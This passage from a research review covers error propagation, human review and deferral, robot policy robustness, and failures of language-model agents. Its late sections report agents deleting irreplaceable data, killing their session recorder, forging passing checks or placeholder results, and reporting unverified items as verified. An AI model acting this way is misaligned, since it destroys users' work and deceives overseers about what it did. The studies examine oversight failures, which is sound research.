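Ghanem proposes measuring this overlap by dividing the observed rate of uncorrected errors by the rate expected if the reviewer and the system erred independently. In the example, before the snow, the ratio is 0.65% divided by 0.2%, or 3.25. Ghanem expects a person and a learned system to share fewer errors than two learned systems do, because their training differs, but would still measure the overlap in each case. The overlap also depends on how people organise the review, because a reviewer who reads the machine's answer before forming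 a view no longer judges independently.

Research on combining human and machine judgements raises the same concern. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2002), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, studied it for a person reading X-ray films for cancer with a computer aid. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) gives an example with two radiologists who are each right 75% of the time. If they trained at the same institution and their errors have a correlation of 0.80, combining their answers according to confidence probably cannot improve on either alone, but it can if the correlation is 0.40. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) found that, on a range of forecasting benchmarks, current models do not naturally meet the conditions for such gains, and that prompts designed to make their errors differ from people's had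 little effect.

A second worker looking at the same image may therefore add little. A street camera or a list of the day's road closures would give the first worker information that the robot lacked.

### Corrections that make things worse

A reviewer can also refuse a correct turn. If this happens on a share $f$ of the correct steps, the step error rate under review becomes

$$e(1-c) + (1-e)f$$

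Review does net harm when $(1-e)f$ exceeds $ec$, where $e$ is the system's error rate per step, $c$ is the fraction of errors the reviewer corrects, and $f$ is the fraction of correct steps the reviewer wrongly overrides. With $e = 0.01$ and $c = 0.8$, this happens when $f$ exceeds about 0.8%. Wrong overrides do substantial damage even at rates well below that threshold. If the reviewer spoils one correct step in 500, the chance of getting 100 decisions all right falls from 82% to 67%.

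*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) makes a similar distinction between "opportunity", where handing a decision to a person could correct an error, and "risk", where it could replace a right answer with a wrong one. The opportunity shrinks as the machine improves. At $e = 0.001$, the worker does more harm than good if they make more than 0.08% of correct steps wrong. A better machine may also lead people to correct it less, an effect that *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) calls a "dominance trap".

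These thresholds apply when all errors are equally bad. If the average uncaught error does ten times as much harm as a wrong refusal, review remains worthwhile until the worker spoils about 8% of correct steps.

A correction can also remove one error but leave the task in a bad state. In an audit of clinical AI systems, *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026) separates three outcomes: whether the original error is gone by the next step, whether that step is also medically defensible, and whether a new, unrelated hazard appears within two steps. The formulas above count an error as caught once it is gone, so they overstate the benefit of corrections that lead to another unsafe state.

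### Catching an error in time

Suppose a monitoring worker notices 80% of the robot's errors but reaches the controls in time to correct only half of those. The catch rate is 0.4, and the success rate over 100 decisions is 55%. If an action is irreversible and takes effect at once, such as injecting a drug, noticing the mistake afterwards does not reduce the error in that task.

Auditing logs can still reduce errors in later tasks. If the logs help the makers halve the error rate per step from 1% to 0.5%, the success rate of an unreviewed delivery rises from 37% to 61%. Across a large fleet, this improvement may be worth more than a full-time reviewer for one robot.

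When damage is reversible, regular checks can stop it from spreading. The robot that errs on 1% of steps and never recovers alone loses about 37 of 100 steps. If a worker checks it after every ten steps and always puts it back on course, it loses about 5. Wang and colleagues cite a survey of 86 deployed systems in which 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened.

Ghanem recommends deciding in advance which actions the machine can safely take without approval. If the organisation can reverse an action within a tolerable time, the machine may take it at full speed, and people audit it afterwards. Other actions must wait for approval, and the machine may not take any that cannot wait. This rule fails where stopping is itself unsafe, as in the middle of a road.

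### A simulation of checks before payment

*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulates staff checking cases before payment, when a correction still prevents the error. SNAP is the US programme that helps low-income households buy food. From October 2027, states whose payment errors reach 6% of benefits must pay part of the benefit costs. The simulation uses official records of errors from 2024 and compares three ways of directing the checks: a statistical model that ranks cases by risk, a hypothetical language model that flags particular discrepancies, and a combination of the two. No case affects another, so errors do not propagate and the results depend only on how many errors staff remove.

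Chohlas-Wood assumes that the language model flags 80% of the errors visible in a case file and that reviewers correct 80% of the flagged errors. Together they remove 64% of the visible errors, but none of the errors that leave no trace in the file, such as wages from a job the applicant never mentioned. Of the 27 jurisdictions that started at or above the 6% limit, flags alone brought 19 below it, risk ranking alone brought 25, and the two combined brought 26. When Chohlas-Wood varied which kinds of error the language model could detect, the number that flags alone brought below the limit ranged from 14 to all 27.

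When reviewers corrected 60%, 80% and 100% of flagged errors, the combined method brought 24, 26 and 27 jurisdictions below the limit, respectively. Lowering the language model's detection rate to 60%, rather than the correction rate, left 25 below the limit. Failed corrections had a larger effect than missed detections because, in the simulated procedure, staff did not search a flagged case any further but could still search a case that the model had missed.

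Costs also depended on human performance. Under the main assumptions, reaching the limit with risk ranking alone typically cost about seven times as much as with the combined method. When Chohlas-Wood raised the success rate of ordinary checks from 50% to 80%, the ratio fell to 2.8. All these rates are assumptions, and nobody has yet shown that a language model can find SNAP errors this reliably. In the simulation, false flags take up reviewers' time but never lead them to make a correct payment wrong, so $f$ is zero.

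### When requests outrun the staff

Suppose a fleet of delivery robots makes 1,000 decisions a minute and escalates 1% of them to human reviewers. The reviewers receive 10 requests a minute and can clear 20. Then snow raises the escalation rate to 10%. The reviewers now receive 100 requests a minute, so the queue grows by 80 a minute and reaches 800 after ten minutes. If they answer requests in order, a new one waits 40 minutes, which is too long for a robot standing behind a reversing lorry.

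When the snow melts and requests fall back to ten a minute, the staff need another 80 minutes to clear the queue. Outside shift is especially hard on this arrangement because one event can affect many vehicles at once, as Waymo's backlog of requests from its driverless taxis showed. Ample staffing on an average day is a poor guide to how the system will cope with such an event.

### Choosing which decisions to send to a person

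A *deferral rule* determines which cases go to a person. If the expert is infallible and has no queue, the system should defer whenever the expected penalty for its own error exceeds the penalty for asking. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard et al., 2026) adds a queue. In its main experiments, the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and 0.25 for a review, so without a queue the system should defer whenever its chance of being right is below 75%.

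Each waiting request adds a further penalty of 0.03 per round, and the expert has a 35% chance of clearing a request in any round. Their formula therefore lowers the threshold to at most 69% even when the queue is empty, and lowers it further as the queue grows. The system must accept some doubtful answers that it would have referred to the expert if the queue were shorter. *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024) proposes a similar trade-off for content moderation.

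A rule for deferring cases to an expert is only as good as the system's estimate of its own reliability. Saketos and colleagues had a small language model answer each medical examination question 20 times. When all 20 answers agreed, the shared answer was right only 79% of the time. Their method learns the true accuracy from the expert's corrections, but it gets corrections only for the cases it defers. They also assume in their analysis that accuracy at each level of confidence stays constant, which may not hold under distribution shift.

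Systems of similar accuracy can therefore need very different amounts of review. Wang and colleagues cite two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of cases and the other 29.6%, presumably because the second was better at identifying its own likely errors.

If attention is limited, the best escalation rate can be below 100%. Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions an hour, including ten errors, and eight of the errors are among the 100 decisions it rates as most doubtful. A worker who reviews only those 100 has 36 seconds for each and might catch 80% of the eight errors, or 6.4. A worker who reviews all 1,000 has 3.6 seconds for each and might catch 30% of the ten errors, or 3. But if the doubt ratings are no better than chance, the 100 decisions contain only one error on average, and it is better to review everything.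 An escalation rate that worked well can therefore become a poor choice after a shift that makes the system confident in its errors.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated a coding agent's reviewer and found that the safest escalation rate was 64–72%. This result follows from the assumption that the reviewer tires and is not a finding about real people.

Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, designed FALCON, a rule for dividing cases between a human expert and a machine that accounts for how many cases the expert has already handled. They tested it on image classification with simulated experts who warm up and then tire. In the most severe version, the expert's accuracy falls from above 90% to below 50% within 80 images. Dividing the images worked better than giving all of them to either the expert or the machine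 when the expert tired, but not when the expert stayed above 80% accuracy throughout.

Zhang and colleagues also modelled the expert's decline on one measured in radiologists, whose recall fell from 78% to 66% over 100 mammogram readings. FALCON again did better than the other deferral methods, although the images were of colon tissue and the expert was still simulated. The simulated expert's mistakes do not depend on how difficult an image is, so the expert and the classifier do not tend to fail on the same images. This probably makes combining them look more useful than it would be in practice.

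## Experiments with robots and simulated vehicles in unfamiliar conditions

To measure how an unfamiliar condition affects a policy, experimenters train it in one setting and then change one thing, such as the position of a camera, the starting pose of a robot arm, the lighting or the layout of the road. They run the policy many times with and without the change and count the failures. If nothing else differs between the two sets of runs, the change caused the extra failures.

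These runs are *closed-loop*, meaning that the policy's actions determine its next inputs. A simpler test gives the policy an image from a recorded drive and measures how far its proposed action is from the driver's. The next image comes from the recording, whatever the policy proposes. Suppose a policy steers 5 cm too far to the right at every decision. On recorded data, its error never exceeds 5 cm, which looks like a good score. In closed loop, the car is 2 metres off course after 40 decisions, and its camera shows a view of the road that no training drive contained. Scoring on recorded data therefore estimates the step error rate in situations the expert encountered, but does not measure error propagation.

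### Driving on roads unlike the training town

Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, ran an early closed-loop test of driving policies in unfamiliar conditions. They trained the policies on an autopilot's demonstrations in one simulated town, then tested them on hills, roundabouts and turns that were not right angles, which had not occurred in training. A trip succeeded if the car reached its destination without an accident or a traffic violation.

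Two existing methods, trained in the same town, had completed almost 100% of trips in a second town on a standard benchmark. In the roundabouts, one completed 8% of trips and the other 20%. Poor perception cannot fully explain these failures, because a version of the weaker method that received the exact state of the scene from the simulator completed none of the roundabout trips and at most 5% of the others.

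Filos and colleagues then changed how the car chose a plan. They trained several models on resampled versions of the same demonstrations, and each model scored a plan by how likely the expert was to drive that way. The models' scores tend to differ more in unfamiliar scenes than in familiar ones. Suppose three models give plan A scores of 9, 8 and 1, and all give plan B a 5. A planner that ranks plans by their highest or average score picks A. One that ranks them by their lowest score picks B, because one model's score for A means the expert would be very unlikely to drive that way.

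| How the planner scores a plan | Unusual turns | Hills | Roundabouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 74% | 70% | 20% |
| Most favourable of several | 69% | 75% | 6% |
| Average of several | 84% | 98% | 38% |
| Least favourable of several | 87% | 88% | 42% |

Caution roughly doubled the success rate in roundabouts, but the car still failed most of the time. Each figure comes from 40 to 70 trips. Disagreement between the models also can't expose a bad plan if they all rate it highly, which could happen because they all learned from the same town.

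The study also compared the planners on recorded drives. In Boston, the planner that trusted the most favourable model predicted the driver's path with an average position error about 3% smaller than the single model's. In the simulated roundabouts, however, it completed 6% of trips, while the single model completed 20%. A planner can therefore score better on recordings but drive worse. The comparison between the two kinds of test is imperfect, because the recordings came from real streets and Filos and colleagues could not ensure that they differed from the training data.

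### Robot arms after a change of camera, pose or object

Much of the recent evidence concerns *vision-language-action models*, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Researchers often test them on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks in which an arm handles household objects. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that LIBERO's test tasks repeat its training tasks, with barely visible differences in the objects' starting positions. A high score may therefore mean only that the model can repeat its training tasks.

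Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten models in *LIBERO-Plus*, changing seven conditions one at a time. The table gives success rates for three of the models and an average over all ten.

| Condition | Ten-model average | OpenVLA-OFT | $\pi_0$ | UniVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 91% | 97% | 94% | 95% |
| Camera viewpoint | 28% | 60% | 16% | 4% |
| Arm's starting pose | 31% | 37% | 7% | 50% |
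| Image noise | 51% | 77% | 79% | 25% |
| Object layout | 61% | 77% | 70% | 34% |
| Lighting | 61% | 86% | 80% | 59% |
| Wording of instruction | 65% | 82% | 61% | 72% |
| Background | 68% | 92% | 79% | 80% |

At the sizes Fei and colleagues chose, changes to the camera and the starting pose reduced performance the most. They call the changes modest, which describes a 2-degree turn of the camera better than a move of up to 75 degrees around the scene. *RoboSeed* (2026), which ran the same test on another model, warns that the categories differ in difficulty, so comparing them does not show why one reduces performance more than another.

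Moving the camera may disrupt a robot more than brighter light does because it changes how a position in the image corresponds to a movement of the arm. Brighter light leaves a bowl in the same part of the image. A second camera on the robot's wrist seems to help. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 60% of runs with a changed viewpoint, but a version without the wrist camera succeeded in 17%. When Fei and colleagues blacked out the main camera, three models with wrist cameras still completed 43% to 67% of tasks.

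The starting-pose test is the most relevant of the seven to error propagation, because an arm that starts in an unfamiliar pose is in much the same situation as one that has just moved there by mistake. A low score therefore suggests poor recovery. The test measures recovery directly only if the altered poses resemble those that the model's own errors produce, and Fei and colleagues did not check this.

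Fei and colleagues retrained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful runs in varied scenes. Its success rate under camera changes rose from 56% to 93%, but its success rate from altered starting poses rose only from 22% to 30%.

Moving objects to new places can make tasks even harder. When Zhou and colleagues moved the target object more than 0.2 simulator units from its usual position, the success of OpenVLA and $\pi_0$ fell to zero. The success of a newer model, $\pi_{0.5}$, did not reach zero until about 0.4. The layout row in the table shows a smaller effect because it also includes runs in which Fei and colleagues only added distracting objects, which several models handled well.

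#### Results from 2026

Newer models lose less overall. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that $\pi_{0.5}$ averaged 84.6% across the LIBERO-Plus changes. In its developers' own tests, the new method in *ΔWAM* (2026) scored 98.2% on the original tasks and 87.8% on the changed ones. It scored 96.2% from altered starting poses, so weakness to those changes is not inherent in learning from the standard demonstrations. But it scored only 60.9% with a changed camera. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) tested six models and found the same two weak points, with average success of 58% under camera changes and 60% under changes to the robot.

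The best model in familiar conditions is often not the best in unfamiliar ones. In *IndustrialVLA-Bench*, Xiaomi-Robotics-0 scored highest on the unchanged tasks but averaged 73.9% when they were changed, while OpenPI started below several other models and averaged 85.3%. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026) found a similar reversal, with AVA-VLA falling from 95% to 50% and CogACT from 94% to 58%.

*LIBERO-RIG* (2026) keeps the tasks the same and changes only the robot's hardware and setup, for example by remounting a camera, slowing the control rate or wearing down the gripper pads. These changes affect how a system observes and how it carries out its policy, the two gaps that Wibowo and colleagues had found in earlier research. The pooled success rate across models fell from 93% to 77% at medium severity and 51% at the highest. Training on altered images did not protect against faults that left the images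 unchanged, such as worn gripper pads.

None of these averages forecasts how often a robot will fail in use, because each depends on the mix of conditions the benchmark's makers chose. In LIBERO-Plus, camera changes make up 1,599 of the 10,030 variants, according to *DIVA* (2026). If a factory bolted its camera down and the camera was out of place in 1% of runs, OpenVLA-OFT's success rates would give an overall success rate of about 96.7%. On a mobile robot whose camera was out of place half the time, the overall rate would be 78%. Estimating success in a particular workplace therefore requires records of how often the camera is out of place there, as well as the two success rates from the experiments.

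Real conditions also change together. When Fei and colleagues tested OpenVLA-OFT under two changes at once, it did worse than each change's separate effect predicted. For example, if each change alone cut success from 100% to 80%, independent effects would leave 64%, but the actual success rate would be lower. Testing one change at a time can therefore make a policy look safer than it is when the camera has slipped and the light is poor.

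### Does running several actions per decision prevent compounding?

The perturbation tests count failed tasks, so they do not distinguish a policy that makes many independent mistakes from one whose first mistake causes the rest. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, a study published in August 2026, comes closer to testing error propagation directly.

Action chunking relies on *open-loop execution*, in which the robot carries out several actions without taking a new observation. This often improves success, up to a point. The usual explanation is that fewer decisions give errors fewer chances to compound. The mathematics of compounding error and a simulation by Simchowitz and colleagues both offer some support for this. In one of their artificial systems, built to make errors grow, carrying out four or eight actions at a time reduced the error of a learned policy.

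The August study proposes a different explanation. People who demonstrate a task use their memory. For example, someone fitting a table leg may pause for a second to line it up and then push it in. A typical policy receives only the last one or two camera frames, which look the same throughout the pause, so its input doesn't show how long the pause has lasted. If it chooses a new action at every step, it may hover there until time runs out. A policy that commits to ten actions at once is more likely to get through the pause.

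In a simulated furniture task, a robot arm had to pick up a table leg, insert it and screw it in. The researchers first compared policies trained on a human operator's demonstrations with policies trained on those of a memoryless script, which used only the current and previous states. The policies always planned 15 actions and carried out between 1 and 15 of them before taking a new observation. With human demonstrations, an intermediate number worked best. With the script, success was highest when the policy took a new observation after every action, and it fell almost steadily as the number of actions rose. When the researchers added pauses and other memory-dependent behaviour to the script, an intermediate number again worked best. The same difference between human and memoryless demonstrations appeared on three other simulated tasks.

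They then tried to reduce compounding error by other means. If the usual explanation were right, policies that looked again after every action should have gained most, because they have the most chances to compound their errors. The researchers made two attempts, both on the furniture task only:

- They increased the number of demonstrations, so that the policy had examples of more situations. With 100 demonstrations from the memoryless script, carrying out four actions at a time worked best, which fits the usual explanation. From 200 to 1,000 demonstrations, extra data only slightly favoured shorter runs of actions.
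- They used a variant of DAgger, adding 40 corrections of the policy's own failures in each of three rounds. The best number of actions did not noticeably change for policies trained on the script with memory, and it shifted slightly towards shorter runs for those trained on the memoryless script.

Giving the policy a longer memory had a much larger effect. With 200 human demonstrations, the furniture policy did best with six actions at a time when it had two frames of memory, but with only one or two actions when it had 16 or 20 frames. The researchers found a similar shift on two real tasks with a two-armed robot, tipping a single pill out of a bottle and sliding a slip of paper into a small bag.

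| Task | Frames of memory | 2 actions at a time | 4 actions | 8 actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pill | 2 | 50% | 60% | 75% |
| One pill | 8 | 90% | 80% | 60% |
| Paper slip | 2 | 60% | 40% | 80% |
| Paper slip | 8 | 85% | 70% | 55% |

Each figure comes from only 20 trials, so the change in pattern is more convincing than any single number. The best result on the paper task rose from 16 successes to 17, which could easily be chance. So could the difference on the furniture task with 1,000 scripted demonstrations, where the best long-memory policy succeeded in 93.2% of runs and the best short-memory policy in 90.6%. Longer memory probably lets a robot look again more often without losing performance, but it is less certain that it makes the robot much better overall.

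The August paper concludes that compounding error matters, especially when data are scarce, but is not the main reason open-loop execution helps. That conclusion rests on one task and three rounds of corrections. An earlier study by other researchers found that longer runs of actions still helped when the demonstrator used no memory. The August paper suggests that a small training set or an unreliable demonstrator might explain the conflict, but it does not include a rerun of that experiment.

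Robot policies that carried out many actions between observations often missed the socket or failed to react when the table top slid away. These failures became rare when the policy took a new observation after roughly every action, because it could correct its aim. Open-loop execution can therefore prevent recovery from a small error. Policies with short memories had a different problem when they took observations often. They kept repeating the same alignment movement, and a policy that had entered such a loop once was likely to repeat it. No single movement was badly wrong, but each one returned the arm to a situation in which the policy chose the same movement again.

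### Skilled pursuit of the wrong goal

Unfamiliar conditions can make a system less skilled, but a system can also keep its skills and use them for the wrong purpose, which researchers call *goal misgeneralisation*. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) gave a well-known example in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the far end of the level. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end, often passing the coin on the way. Getting the coin and reaching the end had earned the same reward in training, so nothing had taught the agent to distinguish them.

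Robot arms can also repeat a learned task when the instruction or the objects change. Fei and colleagues took a scene in which the arm had learned to pick up a can of alphabet soup and changed the instruction to ask for the tomato sauce instead. Success fell nearly to zero, and the arm tended to carry out the original task. Zhou and colleagues replaced the salad dressing with alphabet soup but still asked for the dressing, and the arm grasped the soup. It also carried out the usual task when the instruction was a string of random letters.

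The wording row in the earlier table shows that OpenVLA-OFT kept most of its success when Fei and colleagues rephrased the instructions. This may not reflect a good grasp of language, because on one group of tasks the model did almost as well with no instruction at all.

The robot results are a less clear case of a wrong goal than the video game results, because the robot arms showed little skill in the changed conditions. Zhou and colleagues think that the arms mostly repeat memorised movements. When the researchers removed the salad dressing altogether, the arm closed its gripper on empty air. The game agent could find its way through levels it had never played, so its skill clearly survived the change.

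A robot can act unsafely in unfamiliar conditions with no visible loss of skill. Suppose a kitchen robot has learned to fetch cooking oil from one spot on a shelf, and someone leaves drain cleaner there. If the robot fumbles the bottle, a person watching would probably notice. If it picks the bottle up smoothly and pours it into the pan, the person could miss the error. So could a planner that looks for disagreement between models, since every model may have learned the same movement. Both runs would count simply as failures in a success rate. *Is Success All You Need?* (2026) therefore proposes measuring how a robot's behaviour changes under altered inputs, as well as whether it completes the task.

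## Tests and annotated runs of language-model agents

Like a robot, a language-model agent that makes a mistake may end up in an unfamiliar situation. It also has unfamiliar text to read, because it chooses each action after reading a record of its earlier actions and their results. Researchers can test directly whether old mistakes cause new ones by editing that record before the model reads it. They can also read the record afterwards and mark the step where the run went wrong.

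### Planting errors in a model's history

Sinha and colleagues chose a task in which every step is easy and requires no planning or outside knowledge. The model receives a list of five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. At each turn the researchers name one word, and the model looks up its number, adds it to a running total and reports the result. Five of the seven models in the main test were right almost every time on the first turn. But by turn 15, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having reported every total correctly. If its accuracy had stayed at 99% per turn, that chance would have taken 69 turns to fall below 50%.

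Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on. The researchers scored each turn by whether the model correctly updated its previous total, even if that total was already wrong, so an inherited error did not count as a new one. The two remaining possible explanations are that models cope less well with long texts, or that their own wrong answers lead them to give more wrong answers. Ordinary runs cannot separate the two, because by turn 100 the text is long and also contains many mistakes.

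Sinha and colleagues therefore wrote the histories themselves. They made a chosen share of the answers in earlier turns wrong, from none upwards, and then measured the model's accuracy at a fixed later turn. In an ordinary run, a model might err both early and late because the sums happened to be hard, so counting errors does not show that the early ones caused the later ones. Here the researchers set the number of early errors, so difficulty could not have produced them, and they kept the histories equally long, so length could not explain differences in accuracy. If accuracy at turn 100 falls as the share of planted errors rises, the planted errors caused the fall.

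Accuracy fell. Larger models lost less accuracy as runs got longer, and those with more than 200 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no errors. Planting errors in the history still lowered their accuracy.

Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering kept a stable accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Prompting an ordinary model to write out its working did not stop earlier errors from lowering its accuracy. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained the reasoning models toward correct results rather than likely continuations of the text. These models also start each turn without their earlier reasoning in the context, which may help. The researchers read the reasoning and found that it did not refer back to earlier answers.

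Other remedies were less reliable. Showing a model only its most recent turns helped, but this works in this task because the latest total contains everything the model needs from earlier turns. Prompting the Gemma3 models to recheck their totals helped at first, but the extra text filled their context windows sooner, and their accuracy then collapsed. The reasoning Qwen3 models gained almost nothing from rechecking and sometimes made new arithmetic mistakes in the process.

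The running-sum task is a severe test in one respect, because the model gets no signal that a total is wrong, whereas an agent repairing software gets error messages. To see whether anything similar happens in more realistic work, Sinha and colleagues read other researchers' notes on failed runs and looked for agents that kept repeating earlier mistakes. They estimate that this pattern appears in about 20% of failures on GAIA (research questions that need tools), 33% on WebShop (simulated shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks described in text). These figures show only a resemblance to the running-sum results, since an agent may repeat a mistake because it never knew how to do the step.

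### What agents do after a first mistake

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,518 agent runs. In 1,851 runs the agent worked on a computer by typing commands, in 565 it tried to fix reported software bugs, and in 102 it analysed biological data. Human annotators marked the first wrong step in each run. Their agreement on that step, corrected for chance, was 0.73, where 1 is perfect.

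After a first mistake, agents still solved the task in 30.5% of runs. Language models that read the agents' later reasoning judged that the agents never noticed the mistake in 38.5% of runs. Rahman and colleagues call both findings directional because they rest on smaller samples than the rest of the study.

The definition of a mistake probably lowers the recovery rate. The study counted a step as a mistake only if it was a decision that changed something, was wrong on the evidence available at the time, and led away from any path that could still solve the task. Mistyping a command and correcting it at once may not count. The study therefore measures recovery from fairly serious errors. It also leaves out failures with no single decisive mistake, which made up about 43% of the failed runs according to annotators.

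The two larger groups of runs gave very different results.

| | Software repair | Computer use |
|---|---|---|
| Solved the task after a first mistake | 72% | 19% |
| Next step wrong after a correct step | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Next step wrong after a wrong step | 40.4% | 58.1% |
| Failed runs whose last step looked correct | 71% | 88% |

Agents repairing software overlooked their mistakes in 76% of cases but usually solved the task anyway, whereas agents using a computer usually noticed their mistakes but usually failed. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback. A software agent can learn from a failing test that something is wrong even if its own reasoning missed it, and can confirm the repair when the test passes. This explanation is plausible, but the two groups also differed in their tasks and in the agents that attempted them, and nobody checked it by removing the tests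 from one set of runs.

Within each domain, agents that noticed the mistake recovered about as often as agents that did not, with a difference of at most two percentage points. Pooling all the runs makes noticing appear harmful, because agents notice most often in computer use, where recovery is rare for other reasons. The overall recovery rate of 30.5% mostly reflects computer use, which supplied most of the runs, and an equal mix of the two domains would have given about 45%.

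### Does one wrong step cause the next?

The middle rows of the table are the most direct evidence of error propagation in these runs. After a wrong step, the next step was 13.7 times as likely to be wrong in software repair and 10.9 times as likely in computer use. However, these ratios pool steps from easy and hard tasks, which alone can produce a large ratio.

Suppose that 90% of steps belong to easy tasks, where the agent errs 1% of the time, and 10% belong to hard tasks, where it errs 50% of the time. Suppose also that no error affects later steps. After a wrong step, the task is probably a hard one. Across all runs, the next step is wrong 42.5% of the time after a wrong step and 3.6% of the time after a correct one, a ratio of about 12 even though no errors propagate.

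The real ratio probably combines both effects. The planted-error experiment shows that mistakes can cause further mistakes in some models, and an agent working in a corrupted folder presumably does worse than one in a clean folder. Rahman and colleagues also had language models sort the mistakes into new ones and consequences of earlier ones. The share of new mistakes fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 39% in the last third. But two judging models agreed only moderately on which mistakes were new, and the study describes no adjustment of the ratios for task difficulty. Comparing repeated runs of the same task, some with an early error and some without, would remove much of the effect of task difficulty.

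Even a ratio of 14 does not by itself mean that total error grows faster than the number of decisions. Assume that the whole jump is causal and that the chance of an error depends only on the step before. In software repair, the long-run share of wrong steps, $w$, then satisfies

$$w = 0.404\,w + 0.030\,(1-w)$$

which gives 4.8%, instead of the 3.0% that would hold if errors had no after-effects. In computer use the share rises from 5.3% to about 11%. The agent makes more errors than it otherwise would, but twice as many steps still bring about twice as many errors.

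On the same assumption, a streak of wrong steps lasts on average 1.7 steps in software repair and 2.4 in computer use. Agents therefore return to steps that look correct far more often than they go on to succeed at the task. For example, an agent that has edited the wrong file can save it, document the change and submit it without another mistake. The last row of the table is consistent with this: most failed runs ended on a step that annotators had marked as correct, so an overseer who looked only at that step would have seen nothing wrong.

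### Solved tasks that destroyed data

In one run, an agent building a software project got a disk-full error. It deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment, and then finished the project. The benchmark scored the run as solved. Another agent deleted installed packages from its own environment. A third killed the process recording its session, and that run also counted as a success.

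Rahman and colleagues found these cases by having language models audit every run, including the solved ones. One of these models flagged 65 unsafe actions, mostly overwriting files, deleting data and destroying databases. It judged that none was necessary for the task, that three quarters were irreversible, and that agents acknowledged the risk in only 3%. Many occurred late in long runs, when agents were trying to free resources to continue.

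Depending on the judge, between 3 and 14 of the solved runs contained an irreversible, destructive action. The study's counts imply roughly 1,150 solved runs, so the rate was between about 0.3% and 1.2%. At that rate, an organisation that completed a thousand such tasks a day could expect several destructive actions among them.

More than half of the flagged actions (54%) were steps that the human annotators had marked as correct. The annotators had judged whether a step helped to solve the task, and deleting someone's data may well help. A reviewer who checks only whether the work is progressing can therefore judge progress correctly and still approve an unsafe action. A search for suspicious command patterns would have missed 77% of the flagged actions.

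Some agents also faked their results, for example by writing a placeholder solution or forging a passing check. This happened most often in open-ended, science-style tasks that had no automatic check to expose it. Success rates may therefore misstate whether agents completed the task, in addition to leaving out the damage they caused.

### Evidence that nobody used

Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs of systems in which several language-model agents work together, and traced each failure back to the fault that led to it. In the 88 runs from the larger of two collections, the fault occurred a median of 18% of the way through the run, and the failing result appeared a median of 5.5 steps later.

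In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the record contained evidence that contradicted the error before the run failed, such as a web page that did not support a claim or a message from another agent. In 60 of those 68 runs (88%), an agent had this evidence in its input but did not act on it. In 41 of the 60, no agent mentioned the evidence. In the other 19, an agent acknowledged it and carried on. For example, a verifying agent noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms in question as verified.

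In 29 runs, an agent or tool flagged a problem. The agents typically changed their next action but kept the mistaken belief behind it, and soon returned to the same loop in another form. No response fully removed the error, but Wang and colleagues studied only failed runs. A run in which a response had removed the error would probably have succeeded and been left out of the sample. There was also no comparison group of successful runs, so one cannot conclude from the 72% figure that ignored evidence is more common in failures.

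A language model, Claude, did all the annotation. A separate instance read each run in full and filled in a record with 38 fields, pointing to a specific step or line wherever it located an event. The researchers had several checks on this:

- A program confirmed that every record used the permitted categories.
- For the 88 runs, people had previously marked the decisive mistake. Claude had not used these labels, and its choice was within one step of theirs in 59% of runs. It chose an earlier step in 37 runs and a later one in 11.
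- The researchers themselves examined the 11 runs in which Claude's choice came later.

Choosing an earlier step is not necessarily a disagreement, since a wrong assumption can enter a plan several steps before an agent acts on it. But no human annotated the same runs with the same protocol, so it is unknown how far a person would have agreed with Claude about the contrary evidence. Claude also knew that every run had failed, which makes warning signs easier to find.

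Errors may start later in other agent runs. Many of the runs Wang and colleagues studied were very short, with a median of nine steps in one of the two main systems, so 18% of a run could mean its second step. In the failed software runs Rahman and colleagues released, the median first mistake came at step 14 and the median run had 23 steps. In computer use, those medians were step 7 and 24 steps. The two studies also define the start of an error differently, so the comparison is rough.

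Human labels can also mislead. Wang and colleagues used a simple text search and found that 26 of 58 runs of one system had crashed when the model provider's content filter blocked a request. In 25 of them, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. People had blamed 21 of those failures on an agent that was not involved in the crash.

### Can another model find the mistake?

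Claude, which annotated the failed runs, judged that an independent model reading the unused evidence in the record could have caught the fault in 74% of them, and that human review could have done so in 33%. These figures are judgments based on logs, since Wang and colleagues did not rerun any agent with either safeguard in place.

Rahman and colleagues tested the idea more directly with TRAVERSE, a benchmark of 1,423 runs in which people have marked the first mistake. They asked six large language models to find that mistake. The best model found the exact step in 26.8% of failed software runs and 32.3% of failed computer-use runs. GPT-5.5 came within three steps of the mistake in about half of the failed runs in both domains. It found the exact step 63% of the time in runs of biological data analysis, which were much shorter.

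One of the six, Claude Opus 4.6, found the exact step in only 7% of failed software runs. This is a reason to be cautious about using Claude as the sole annotator, although Wang and colleagues gave it different runs and a longer protocol, and told it that each run had failed.

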